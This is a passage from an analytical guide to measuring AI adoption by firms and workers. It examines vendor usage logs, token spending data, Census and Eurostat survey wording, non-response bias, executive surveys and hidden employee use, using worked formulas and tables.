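If the true share is 75% and the error rate is 10%, the measured share is 70%. A better model that cuts the error rate to 5% would raise the measured share to 72.5%, even if nobody changed how they use AI. Even within the January edition, computing tasks make up 46% of API records in one chapter and 52% in another.

Anthropic mostly publishes shares of usage, which can fall while use grows. If API traffic triples and a task's share drops from 10% to 5%, customers are doing 50% more of that task. Without totals, a reader cannot tell this growth from a real decline.

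Anthropic also decides what to publish and when. The June edition adds material on recipes, tax deadlines and users' hopes for the future, but its main text omits the two API measures that readers could follow through earlier editions. In November, Anthropic still listed June 26 as the date of the Index's last update. The company concedes that analyses by AI labs "often answer the lab's questions" rather than those of outside researchers.

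### Logs from other companies

Researchers can check whether a pattern is peculiar to Claude by comparing it with evidence from another company. Anthropic found that coursework makes up a larger share of Claude use in poorer countries, while personal use makes up a larger share in richer ones, and it notes that Microsoft found much the same for AI in general. The agreement makes the broad pattern more credible, but it concerns individuals and countries, not firms.

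A routing platform such as OpenRouter passes its customers' requests to many companies' models. Its logs can show a customer moving work from one provider to another, which no single provider's logs can. However, they omit firms that connect to providers directly. Firms that use a router have also already made switching easy, so their behavior is a poor guide to how easily other firms could switch.

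Okta, an identity provider, sells the software employees use to sign in to their work applications. For *The Okta Enterprise AI Index*, it analyzed sign-ons to 109 AI products at more than 20,000 organizations from June 2022 to June 2026. Unlike payment data, sign-on data can reveal unused seats, as it would if the broker paid for 80 seats for a writing assistant and only 25 people ever logged in.

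In June 2026, most of these organizations used more than one AI platform. But Okta's list of AI platforms includes Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, and a sign-on to Microsoft 365 doesn't show whether the employee signed in for the AI assistant or the calendar. An organization that uses Microsoft 365 for email and ChatGPT for drafting would apparently count as having two AI platforms. Okta also excludes models that firms reach through cloud platforms. No employee signs in when a program calls an API, so the broker's claims sorter, which it depends on most, would not appear.

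### Token volume against token spending

Ramp's token sample avoids the limits of a single provider, because it combines usage and billing data from several. It also shows why growth in AI use depends on the unit. In the four weeks to October 23, 2026, volume rose 37.1% and spending 8.9%, which implies a change in average price of

$$\frac{1.089}{1.371} - 1 \approx -20.6\%.$$

The average price per token fell by about a fifth in four weeks. If token volume and spending kept growing at the same rates for a year, volume would multiply by about 60 and spending by about three. Analysts could cite the volume figure as evidence of a boom, or the spending figure as evidence that AI companies will disappoint their investors.

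Ramp also publishes its own average price for OpenAI and Anthropic, which fell by 26.8%, from $0.76 to $0.56 per million tokens. Other suppliers are too small to account for the difference. Ramp's figures for each supplier's share of spending and volume imply that the average price for these two fell by about 21%, so Ramp must calculate its published price on some other basis. The size of the fall also depends on the starting point. Earlier in September, Ramp had put the price at $0.68, down from a peak of $1.15 in March. The fall from $0.68 to $0.56 is 18%.

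The average price per token can fall without any supplier cutting its prices, if customers shift more of their work to cheaper models. Suppose a firm uses 10 million tokens of a strong model at $5 per million and 10 million tokens of a small model at $0.50 per million. It pays $55, or $2.75 per million. The next month it uses three times as many tokens of the small model and changes nothing else. Volume doubles, spending rises 18% to $65, and the average price falls 41% to about $1.63. Price cuts certainly contributed this autumn, since both OpenAI and Anthropic announced some, but Ramp's average can't be used to separate their effect from that of a change in the mix of models.

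The growth figures are also uncertain. Ramp says that its token sample does not represent all AI spending on its platform, and it does not say whether the same firms are in both weeks. New customers would raise token volume and spending even if no existing customer had changed its use. The average price would be less affected, because new customers add to both the spending and the tokens used to calculate it.

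Spending is the right measure for a supplier's revenue or a firm's budget, and token volume is the right measure for the amount of text that models process. Neither tracks dependence. Between September and October, falling prices cut the broker's bill for sorting emails by about a quarter, but losing the service would have hurt the broker as much in October as in September.

Tokens also don't measure a fixed amount of work. In the June edition, Anthropic found that work conversations about building apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. Conversations that matched pharmacists' tasks used a twentieth as many tokens as those that matched statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much.

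### The weekend test

In Ramp's data, Sunday accounted for 9.8% of businesses' weekly token use in the last quarter of 2025 and 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5% share of card transactions. If AI agents were working around the clock without direction, Sunday's share would be about 14.3%, the same as any other day's. Kharazian and Stevens conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

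The match with card payments is less informative than it looks. Restaurants, flights and automatic renewals all put card transactions on a Sunday, and there is no particular reason why people should use AI at work in the same weekly pattern. A better way to test the claim is to treat tokens as a mixture. Let $a$ be the share of weekly tokens from processes that run evenly all week, and $h$ the share of all other tokens that falls on Sunday. Sunday's overall share is then

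$$s = \frac{a}{7} + (1-a)h, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{s-h}{1/7-h}.$$

Ramp reports $s$, but nobody has measured $h$. The table shows what different values would imply.

| Sunday share of tokens that follow the workweek ($h$) | Round-the-clock share, late 2025 | Round-the-clock share, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69% | 44% |
| 3% | 60% | 29% |
| 6% | 46% | 4% |

So round-the-clock processes cannot have produced more than about 44% of tokens in the third quarter, and they may have produced almost none. For any constant value of $h$, their share fell between the two periods. This is good evidence that always-on agents do not yet dominate business use, but it doesn't show that they are becoming rarer. If total weekly volume grew by more than 56% between the two periods, Sunday volume rose even though its share fell. Total volume could easily have grown that much, since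 the sample's volume can grow 37% in four weeks.

The larger weakness is that autonomous work can also be concentrated on weekdays. The broker's sorting program runs without an employee starting it, but customers and garages send most of their claims emails on weekdays, so it would have little to do on a Sunday. The activity of a customer service agent that closes tickets alone would also follow its customers' weekly pattern. Other programs run each weekday night, after the day's transactions have been recorded.

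Agents that employees start can also do most of their work unsupervised, as when a programmer gives an agent one instruction in the morning and returns after lunch. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. In the June edition, the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post or article contained a single human prompt, compared with 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat. People start this work, as Ramp infers, but calling it "supervised" overstates how closely they oversee it.

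People also need time to review the results, so agent use may follow the working week. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes human attention as the bottleneck there, although agents run for far more hours than employees work. Even non-technical staff would need half the week to read everything their agents produce. Such a company gains little from running more agents over the weekend if nobody can check the output until days later.

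Ramp's data therefore support the claim that most AI use follows the rhythm of business, but not that a person started each task.

### From code written to software released

Software development is one of the few fields where researchers can follow AI use through to a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined records of AI use with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It used a matched event study, which follows people before and after they adopt something and compares them with similar people who have not.

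The first measure was commits, which are saved changes to code. Autocomplete tools raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive coding agents brought the total gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But the 180% gain came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use. A developer who used to make 100 commits for each release would now make about 215 for each release.

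Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and approve it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard production function with that elasticity shows how strong the limit is. If AI effort $A$ and human effort $H$ have equal weights, an assumption made here only for illustration, output is

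$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

Starting from $A = H = 1$, ten times as much AI effort raises output by only 26% if human effort stays the same. Further increases in AI effort add almost nothing.

The releases may not have gained many users, either. Across four large app marketplaces, the researchers found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use. Some of the extra code may prove useful later, or improve software without leading to a new release. Still, token counts measure the finished product even less directly than commit counts do, so a 37% rise in tokens is weak evidence of a similar rise in useful work.

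### Letting outside researchers study the logs

Outsiders cannot check most of what AI companies publish about usage, because the logs contain private conversations and trade secrets. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of its usage data: Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data by external researchers (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026).

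Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes how independent researchers studied Claude conversations. Each group wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation in a sample of roughly 250,000. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the questions on real Claude conversations from April and May, and its staff inspected the results before sharing them. The researchers received counts and descriptions of groups of conversations, but not the conversations themselves.

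Anthropic's contracts with the three groups limited its review of their studies to user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, confidential business information and accuracy. The groups could publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic removed or edited less than 5% of the material in each study, mainly descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. But it chose the groups, all of which it already knew, and had the final say over which data to share.

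The Stanford group found that more than half of conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, people set the direction while Claude assisted. The first result matters for risk because earlier research had suggested people mostly keep such work for themselves. But Claude judged which tasks were consequential, and nobody could read the conversations to check. Anthropic warns that Claude will give an answer even when a conversation offers little basis for one, and that two runs on the same data will group conversations differently. It withheld one set of Oxford's results because a badly worded question had probably produced misleading groups.

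Anthropic also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the results. In two weeks they could not identify any user, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project.

The pilot's main limitation for studying organizations was that it included only people on free and individual paid plans, not business-plan or API customers. Extending it to businesses would be difficult because Anthropic treats linking an identifiable organization to a non-public activity as a harm its system must prevent. Each study also drew a new sample from a fixed period, so researchers could not follow the same accounts over time.

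## Reading surveys of firms

Payment panels and usage logs cover only the customers of the companies that keep them. A government statistical agency can draw its sample from a register of employers, so its survey also reaches firms that use no AI, rely on a free chatbot or built their own tools. But the survey depends on what one person at each firm knows and chooses to report.

### How the Census Bureau calculates its rate

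Every year the U.S. Census Bureau selects about 1.2 million businesses for the voluntary Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) and divides them into six groups of about 200,000. It sends the questionnaire to one group every two weeks, so each business receives it once every 12 weeks for a year. According to the bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the groups have similar mixes of industries and locations.

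About 20,000 businesses answer in each round, and the bureau gives them extra weight to make up for those that do not. If it invites 100 small building firms in one state and eight reply, each of the eight stands for 12.5 firms. The bureau makes this adjustment by state and firm size, and then again by sector and firm size. The published rate is

$$\text{AI use rate} = \frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{yes}} w_i}{\sum_{i} w_i},$$

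where $w_i$ is the number of businesses that respondent $i$ stands for. The lower sum covers every firm that answered the question, including those that ticked "do not know." Allen puts that group at 10–11% of respondents in late 2025, when about 17.8% said yes. If the firms that didn't know used AI as often as the others, the true rate was about 20%. If all of them used it, the rate was about 28%.

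Successive rounds survey different firms, so a change from one round to the next can mislead. In Kent Applied's table, the rate fell from 18.9% in late January 2026 to 17.5% in early February. But the firms surveyed in early February had last answered 12 weeks earlier, when their rate was 17.3%, so their own rate had risen slightly. Comparing rounds 12 weeks apart, or averaging six rounds, removes most of this noise.

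The two-week window also means that an accountant who uses AI only to prepare quarterly tax filings would answer yes in some rounds and no in others, without changing how she works.

### The change of wording in November 2025

The bureau introduced its old question, about AI "in producing goods or services," in September 2023. Allen explains that the bureau chose this conservative wording to capture significant use. Chatbots are so easy to try that a broader question would also count experiments and incidental use. The narrower wording helps in measuring dependence, because a firm that needs AI to make its product would probably lose more without it than one that uses it to draft press releases.

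The wording did not separate the two cleanly, however. A manager at the invented insurance broker might not know whether sorting claims emails is part of producing a service, even though the broker depends on it. The bureau's interviews showed that some respondents also overlooked uses such as hiring and accounting. The bureau had planned up to 30 of these interviews for early 2025, and its *Generic Information Collection Request* gave priority to companies that had already reported using AI. Interviewing known users helps to find uses that a question misses, but it is a poor way to find firms that wrongly answer yes.

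On November 17, 2025, the bureau began asking whether a firm used AI "in any of its business functions." The rate of reported AI use had been 10% in September. It was 17.3% under the new question, according to Goldschlag, an economist writing for the Economic Innovation Group.

Economists treat this as a natural experiment, a change that allows a comparison although nobody designed it as a test. Its main flaw is that a government shutdown stopped data collection for six weeks, so about two months separate the last answers to the old question from the first answers to the new one. Under the old question, the rate had risen by 3.9 points in a year, a pace that would add about 0.6 points in two months. Even at the faster pace of the following year, growth would explain only about 1.3 of the 7.3 points, so the new wording must account for most of the rest.

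The effect varied by industry, with proportional increases ranging from 47% in professional services to 159% in manufacturing among the five large industries that Allen compares. The manufacturing rate rose by 7.5 percentage points, which implies a change from about 5% to about 12%. Most manufacturers that use AI apparently use it in the office rather than on the production line.

### Why the European survey finds more uses

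Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, coordinates a survey of businesses with ten or more employees. Firms report whether they use any of eight listed technologies, such as speech and image recognition, for any business purpose. In 2025, 19.95% of EU firms used at least one, up from 13.5% in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

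A list reminds respondents of uses they might otherwise forget. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* gives the shares for four of the listed activities: 11.8% of firms used AI to analyze written language, 9.5% to create images, video or audio, 8.8% to generate language and 7.2% to transcribe speech. These shares add up to 37.3%, so the average adopter reported nearly two of the four activities, and many firms had more than one chance to be counted as AI users.

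Eurostat also asks what firms use AI for, so researchers can use its data to approximate the old American question. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that 21% of AI-using firms in the EU use it in production, compared with 35% in marketing and sales and 31% in organizing business processes. On average across countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is five times the share using it in production.

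The St. Louis Fed economists used the European relationship to project how many US firms used AI in any way from how many used it in production. About 7% used it in production in early 2025, which gave a projection of 34% for use of any kind. The October 2025 figure of 10% would give 45.4%. When the Census Bureau asked firms about use of any kind, 17% reported it.

| | EU firms | US firms |
|---|---|---|
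| AI in production | About 4% | 10%, autumn 2025 |
| AI for any purpose | 20%, 2025 | 17.3%, November 2025 |
| Second figure divided by the first | 5 | 1.7 |

The new wording confirmed that the old question missed a lot of AI use, but it closed only a fifth of the gap between 10% and the later projection. The economists rule out firm size as an explanation. Eurostat excludes firms with fewer than ten employees, but excluding them from the US data makes little difference. They think Eurostat's list of technologies is a likelier cause, because the Census Bureau asks one general question with a few examples.

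The projection may also be too high. European firms that use AI for marketing can tick a box for marketing, but the old American question had only one box, and some firms may have ticked it for a marketing tool because they had nowhere else to report it. The American 10% would then already include uses that Eurostat would not classify as production, and multiplying it by a European ratio would count them twice. A bureau could test both explanations by giving each questionnaire to a random half of the same sample.

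These differences make international rankings unreliable. The ONS's June 2026 figure of 35% for British businesses with ten or more employees is well above the Census Bureau's rate of around 21% for all US employers that month, but readers would need to compare the two questions before concluding that British firms are ahead.

### What the 2026 supplement adds

From November 17, 2025 to February 8, 2026, the Census Bureau added a longer set of AI questions to the survey. About 117,000 businesses responded. As in the regular survey, about 18% of firms used AI. Answers to the additional questions show that most of this use was narrow.

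Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer of the 15 listed business functions. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Distribution, production and purchasing were among the least common. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% reported using it for writing or editing, 50% for finding information or technical help and 47% for analyzing documents.

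The bureau also asked whether employees had used AI to help with any work task, and 23% of firms said yes, five points more than had reported using AI as a business. Weighted by employment, the figures were 41% and 32% respectively. At least one firm in 20 therefore had workers using AI but did not report that the business used it. The question about employees covered six months instead of two weeks and included everyday examples such as writing emails, so the extra firms may include some where staff used AI only occasionally and some that don't count employees' use of chatbots as use by the business.

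The most useful survey questions for measuring dependence are about what AI has replaced. The U.S. Census Bureau's questionnaire, *Welcome to the Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), asks whether AI performed a task that an employee used to do, and whether it took over operations from existing software or equipment. A firm that has retired the old software or moved the staff elsewhere can no longer fall back on them.

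About 66% of AI-using firms said they used it only to enhance employees' tasks, so at most 34% had replaced any task. Among firms that had, 71% said it was a small number of tasks. So at most 10% of AI users, or about 2% of all firms, had replaced more than a small number of tasks. This suggests that deep reliance was rare last winter, but the bureau counted tasks without asking how much each one mattered. The broker would truthfully answer "a small number," even though the one task it has replaced accounts for nearly all of its dependence.

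Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment. Firms that used AI in more functions, or invested more in their operations to use it, were more likely to report a decrease. Workers' use of AI for individual tasks had no significant link to job losses once the researchers accounted for those two factors. The correlation doesn't prove that AI caused the cuts, but it is a reason to distinguish AI built into a firm's operations from AI that employees use for individual tasks.

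In September 2026 the bureau proposed to repeat the supplement and move three of its AI questions into the regular survey, including one on generative AI. Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) notes that only businesses that report using AI would see these questions. That would save other firms time, but the regular survey would still miss firms that say they don't use AI even though their employees use generative AI.

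### The latest rates by size and sector

Willison averaged the six Census rounds up to October 4, 2026 for each size of firm.

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Large firms lead partly because they have more chances to qualify. Suppose every team in every company has a 5% chance of using AI, independently of the others. The chance that a company with $n$ teams can answer yes is then

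$$1 - 0.95^{\,n}.$$

If each team in a company independently has a 5% chance of using AI, the chance that at least one team uses it is about 10% in a company with two teams and 90% in a company with 45, although AI is no more common in any part of the larger company. The effect is weaker in practice because real teams influence one another. Firm size can also bias survey answers in the opposite direction, because the person filling in the form probably knows what everyone does in a firm of three people but is less likely to know what every team does in a large one.

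Sector rates differ even more. The figures below count each firm once.

| Sector | Share of firms using AI | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 39.7% | Two weeks to May 3, 2026 |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | Two weeks to May 3, 2026 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | About 33% | Late 2025 |
| Health care and social assistance | 25.3% | Two weeks to November 1, 2026 |
| Real estate and rental | 24% | Late 2025 |
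| Retail trade | About 14% | Two weeks to May 3, 2026 |
| Wholesale trade | 13% | Late 2025 |
| Accommodation and food | 8% | Late 2025 |

The May figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau, the late 2025 figures from Allen and the health care figure from Kent Applied. Goldschlag gives standard errors of 1 to 3 points for sector rates, so small changes may be sampling error. For example, the information sector's rate rose from 37% in late 2025 to 39.7% in May, but the bureau found no statistically significant change over that period.

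A sector's measured rate can change considerably with the weighting. A poster for *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* lists rates of 51% for information, 52% for finance and 54% for professional services, which are 11 to 21 points above the rates in the table. The poster's summary does not include the weighting method, but the rates are probably weighted by employment.

### What a "yes" means in McKinsey's survey

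McKinsey's figure of nearly nine in ten comes from people who each answer for a whole organization. An organization counts if it regularly uses AI in just one business function, so a company with more than $1 billion in revenue could count because of a single marketing team.

McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP. If a country produces a quarter of the world's output but supplies half the respondents, each of its answers counts half as much as it would unweighted. This corrects for imbalances between countries but not between large and small firms within them, so if managers at big companies are more likely to take part, they will still be overrepresented.

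Firm size doesn't fully explain why McKinsey's figure is higher than the Census survey's. In the spring, 37% of US firms with at least 250 employees told the Census survey they used AI. In the supplement, the share was 50–60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. These firms are among the heaviest users in the economy, yet their share was still about 30 points or more below McKinsey's figure.

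Some of the remainder is probably due to who chooses to respond. In the Census questionnaire with the supplement, the first AI question is number 23, after questions about revenue, prices and storm damage, so interest in AI is unlikely to determine who takes part. A survey about AI, by contrast, will appeal more to people who have AI use to report. Allen adds that senior leaders may feel pressure to present themselves as AI users.

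The same respondents were much more cautious about financial results. Benaich notes that 37% attributed any positive effect on earnings before interest and taxes to AI. McKinsey's survey is reasonable evidence that managers at large companies around the world see AI in use somewhere in their organizations, but it can't show what share of companies use AI.

### Four errors and how to recognize them

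Non-response is the most serious threat to the Census figures. About 10% of businesses answered during the supplement. In an earlier filing, the U.S. Census Bureau had expected at least 30%, based on the survey's first two years. Let $p$ be the true share of firms that use AI, $r_1$ the response rate among users and $r_0$ the response rate among non-users. Within a group of firms of the same size, state and sector, the measured share is

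$$m = \frac{p\,r_1}{p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_0}.$$

Suppose 20% of firms use AI. If 12% of AI users and 9.5% of non-users respond, the survey estimate will be 24%. If the response rates are 8% and 10.5%, it will be 16%. The overall response rate is 10% in both cases, so readers can't tell from it whether the estimate is too high or too low.

Non-response bias can be detected when respondents differ from the population in a way that outsiders can check. In Allen's data, firms with 50 or more employees made up 10.5% of respondents but only 5% of US firms. The bureau's weights correct for size, although its top class is "20 or more," which groups a 25-person workshop with a national bank. No register lists which firms use AI, so the bureau can't make the same correction for AI use. Its published margin of error covers only the chance variation from drawing a sample. For 20,000 answers from a simple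 random sample and a rate of 25%, that margin would be about half a percentage point at 90% confidence, far smaller than the possible bias in the example.

Some respondents don't know whether their firm uses AI. Those who say so are counted under "do not know", but those who guess "no" are harder to detect. One sign of such guessing is a higher rate of reported use when the same firms answer a more detailed question. The supplement's rise from 18% to 23% fits that pattern, though the longer period may also explain it.

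Vague definitions cause a different error, because two well-informed people can classify the same firm differently. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* defines AI as systems that "perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence," such as speech recognition and decision-making. Taken literally, this covers a spam filter or a telephone menu that understands speech, but many managers will think only of chatbots. A reader can spot the problem by applying the survey's definition to a few ordinary products.

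Even with a clear definition, a firm's single answer has to cover everything it does with AI. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, proposes counting individual applications instead, each with its own purpose and source. He illustrates the approach partly with a US government inventory of 3,611 AI applications in federal agencies. A similar inventory at the broker would list the writing assistant and the claims sorter separately, and any assessment of dependence has to start with that separation.

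A break in a series usually appears as a sudden jump in many groups at once, as in November 2025, but it can also be invisible. On October 19, 2026, following an executive order, the Census Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI," adding that this was the new name for AI. It also replaced technical examples such as machine learning with practical ones such as forecasting, pricing and customer service.

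The share answering yes rose about as fast after the wording change as before it. The groups questioned in the next two rounds had also answered 12 weeks earlier, and their rates rose by 2.4 and 2.6 points. In the six rounds before the change, the average 12-week rise was 2.5 points, although those comparisons span the annual change of sample in July. The wording could still have had an effect, because clearer examples could have raised the rate while the unfamiliar name lowered it. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share of "do not know" answers rose after the change, which is some evidence of confusion.

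### Checking a headline

Suppose a newspaper reports that "AI use among US businesses has more than doubled in a year, from 10% to 25%." Both numbers are real Census results, and the steps below show how to read them.

1. Compare the exact questions. The 10% is for AI in producing goods or services, and the 25% is for AI in any business function. The first comparable figure is 17.3%, from November 2025.
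2. Look for later changes in wording or method. The 25% comes from after the "Super Intelligence" change, so the safest end point is 24.6%, from early October 2026. The rise is then 7.3 points, a little over two-fifths.
3. Find out who could take part. This survey leaves out farms and people who work alone, so "US businesses" means nonfarm employers.
4. Look up the response rate. At around 10%, the level could be wrong by several points even if the published margin of error is tiny. The trend is safer, provided that the kinds of firms that respond have stayed much the same.
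5. Add the "do not know" answers to the yes answers to get an upper limit, assuming that everyone else answered correctly.
6. Check the weighting. Each firm counts once here, so the figure is not the share of workers whose employers use AI.
7. Ask what the least committed firm could have done and still answered yes. In this survey, one employee's use of a chatbot in the past two weeks might be enough.
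8. To learn about dependence, look past the headline for questions about replaced tasks, retired software and lost staff.

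## Reading surveys of workers and executives

A firm survey collects one answer per firm, from whoever fills in the form. Researchers have to survey workers directly to learn how many use AI at work and for how much of the day.

At the invented insurance broker, a claims handler knows whether she used a chatbot this morning. She probably doesn't know what the broker pays for AI and may never have heard of the program that sorts the claims emails. The managing director approved that program and the writing assistants, but he can only guess how often his 80 employees use them. No employee operates the sorting program, so a worker survey would miss it even if everyone answered truthfully. If the broker automated more work and let go of the staff who used to do it, the share of its workers who use AI might not change.

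### What workers report

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), which has asked American workers every quarter since August 2024, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 41% in November 2025 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

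For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used the survey company Qualtrics, which invites members of a commercial online panel, who earn a few dollars at most for each survey. Qualtrics chooses about 5,000 people per round to resemble American adults aged 18 to 64 in age, sex, education, income and region. The researchers then weight the answers to match the government's monthly household survey.

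People who join online panels may be keener on new software than others of the same age and education, and weighting can't correct for that. The researchers therefore checked the RPS against other surveys. It closely matches government figures for earnings, job tenure and working from home, none of which they used to choose the sample. Its figure for ChatGPT use was also close to that of a survey that recruited people from randomly chosen postal addresses. The ChatGPT comparison is more relevant, but it dates from 2024.

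Each round includes about 3,500 workers, so chance alone can move the adoption rate by a little over two points between rounds. The latest quarterly rise of 1.8 points could therefore be noise, but the 10.1-point rise over the year is too large to be explained that way. Rates for smaller groups vary more. Among managers, the rate rose from 49.6% to 61.5% in a single quarter of 2025, about as much as the rate for all workers rose in nearly two years. Bick and colleagues report that it has since reached 71.9%. Managers clearly use generative AI more than most workers, but single-quarter jumps in their rate deserve little weight.

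Each quarter, the polling company Gallup surveys about 23,000 employees from its own panel. Its rates for 2025 come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, those for early 2026 from Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, and those for the second quarter from Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026).

| Quarter | RPS: use generative AI for their job | Gallup: use AI at least a few times a year | Gallup: a few times a week or more | Gallup: daily |
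|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 35.1% | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| Q3 2025 | 37.4% | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| Q1 2026 | 43.4% | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| Q2 2026 | 45.2% | 52% | 30% | 15% |

Gallup's rate for any use is five to eight points higher, probably because it includes people who use AI only a few times a year and isn't limited to generative AI. Both series rose by 10 to 12 points in a year, which makes the trend more credible than either estimate of the level of use. Daily use nearly doubled over the same year. By August 2026, 16% of employees used AI daily and 32% used it at least a few times a week, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

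The RPS also measures how intensively workers use AI. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous week. They used it during 6.3% of all work hours, and estimated that it saved 2.2% of all work hours. If those users work average hours, they use AI for about 16% of their work time, or six and a half hours of a 40-hour week. The equivalent share in late 2024 was about 14.5%. Most of the growth in assisted hours therefore came from new users, although the blog also emphasizes heavier use by existing ones.

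The researchers show each respondent the ten most important tasks of their occupation, then ask which ones they do and which of those they use generative AI for. Bick and his co-authors call the pattern "widespread but shallow." Four out of five occupations have adoption rates above 20%, but only one in six exceeds 70%, and no single task does. Two accountants who prepare the same kind of report may work quite differently, so an occupation's average rate is a poor guide to how any one accounting firm works.

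### What executives report

The Atlanta Fed asked 1,032 executives about AI in its Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU) in November 2025. The employment-weighted rates of 78% for AI of any sort and 54% for language models come from this survey. The seven categories that executives could choose from, listed by Allen, include robotics and autonomous vehicles, so a factory could count as an AI user because of its robot arms even if nobody there used a chatbot.

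Weighting accounts for little of the difference between these figures and the Census Bureau's 18%. When each firm in the SBU counts equally, 69.4% used AI and 46.4% used language models. The mix of firms matters more, because firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but only 38% of those in the SBU.

The executives themselves use AI lightly. In a typical week, 35% use it for up to an hour and another 29% for between one and five hours. These answers are probably accurate enough about the executives, but they don't show how much their companies use AI. An executive who asks a chatbot to summarize two reports a week may employ programmers who use AI all day.

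### Use that employers don't know about

Some workers use AI without telling their employer, a practice often called shadow AI. In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), researchers surveyed 180 users of language models, and 62% said they had used one secretly. The sample was small, and the researchers asked about secrecy towards anyone, not just employers.

Gallup's data give a rough minimum for use outside official programs. In the second quarter of 2026, 52% of employees used AI at work, but 47% said their organization had adopted it. At least 5% of employees therefore used AI in organizations they did not describe as adopters. In February the minimum was 9%. Some of these employers may know about the use and not object, and some employees may not know what their employer has adopted.

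In early 2025, 35–40% of workers said they used AI, while only 5–7% of firms did. The St. Louis Fed economists concluded that this gap, which hidden use had once seemed to explain, was "mostly illusory" and came from the Census Bureau's old wording. The new wording raised the firms' rate, but it doesn't show how much use remains hidden.

A simple calculation gives a range. Let $W$ be the share of all workers who use AI, $F$ the share who work at firms that report AI use, and $s$ the share of workers at those firms who use it. The share of workers who use AI at firms that don't report it is then

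$$h = W - sF.$$

In November 2025, 35.2% of workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous week. This is the RPS measure closest to the Census Bureau's two-week window. The value of $s$ is unknown, so the table uses two possible values. "None" means that the firms reporting AI use could account for every worker who uses it.

| Source for $F$ | $F$ | $h$ if half of their workers use AI | $h$ if four-fifths do |
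|---|---|---|---|
| Census supplement, AI used by the business | 32% | 19% | 10% |
| Census supplement, AI used by any employee | 41% | 15% | 2% |
| SBU, language models | 54% | 8% | None |
| SBU, AI of any sort | 78% | None | None |

Firms themselves reported the difference between the first two rows, so it is not hidden use. Some of the remainder comes from self-employed people and government workers, whom the RPS includes but the Census Bureau leaves out. On the other hand, $h$ excludes anyone who secretly uses a chatbot at a firm that openly uses AI elsewhere.

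Allen doubts that shadow AI is still a major reason for the gap, because executives report such high rates of adoption. His argument depends on the bottom two rows, and so on the executives' accuracy. If they exaggerate, under the pressure that Allen describes, more of the workers' use could be hidden. The calculation supports a weaker conclusion, that hidden use may explain several points of the gap but most of the gap can be explained without it.

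### Why people might deny using AI

Surveys of workers can understate AI use if people are embarrassed to admit it. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* describes how Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas tested this on students by asking the same questions twice, once about the respondent and once about the respondent's peers. People who won't admit to something themselves may still report it honestly in others.

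Of 338 undergraduates who answered anonymously, 60% said they used AI, and 90% said the average student did, according to The Hechinger Report. When the researchers showed these results to other students and asked them to explain the gap, most cited shame and the fear of seeming unable to do the work. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas says the true rate is probably close to 90%.

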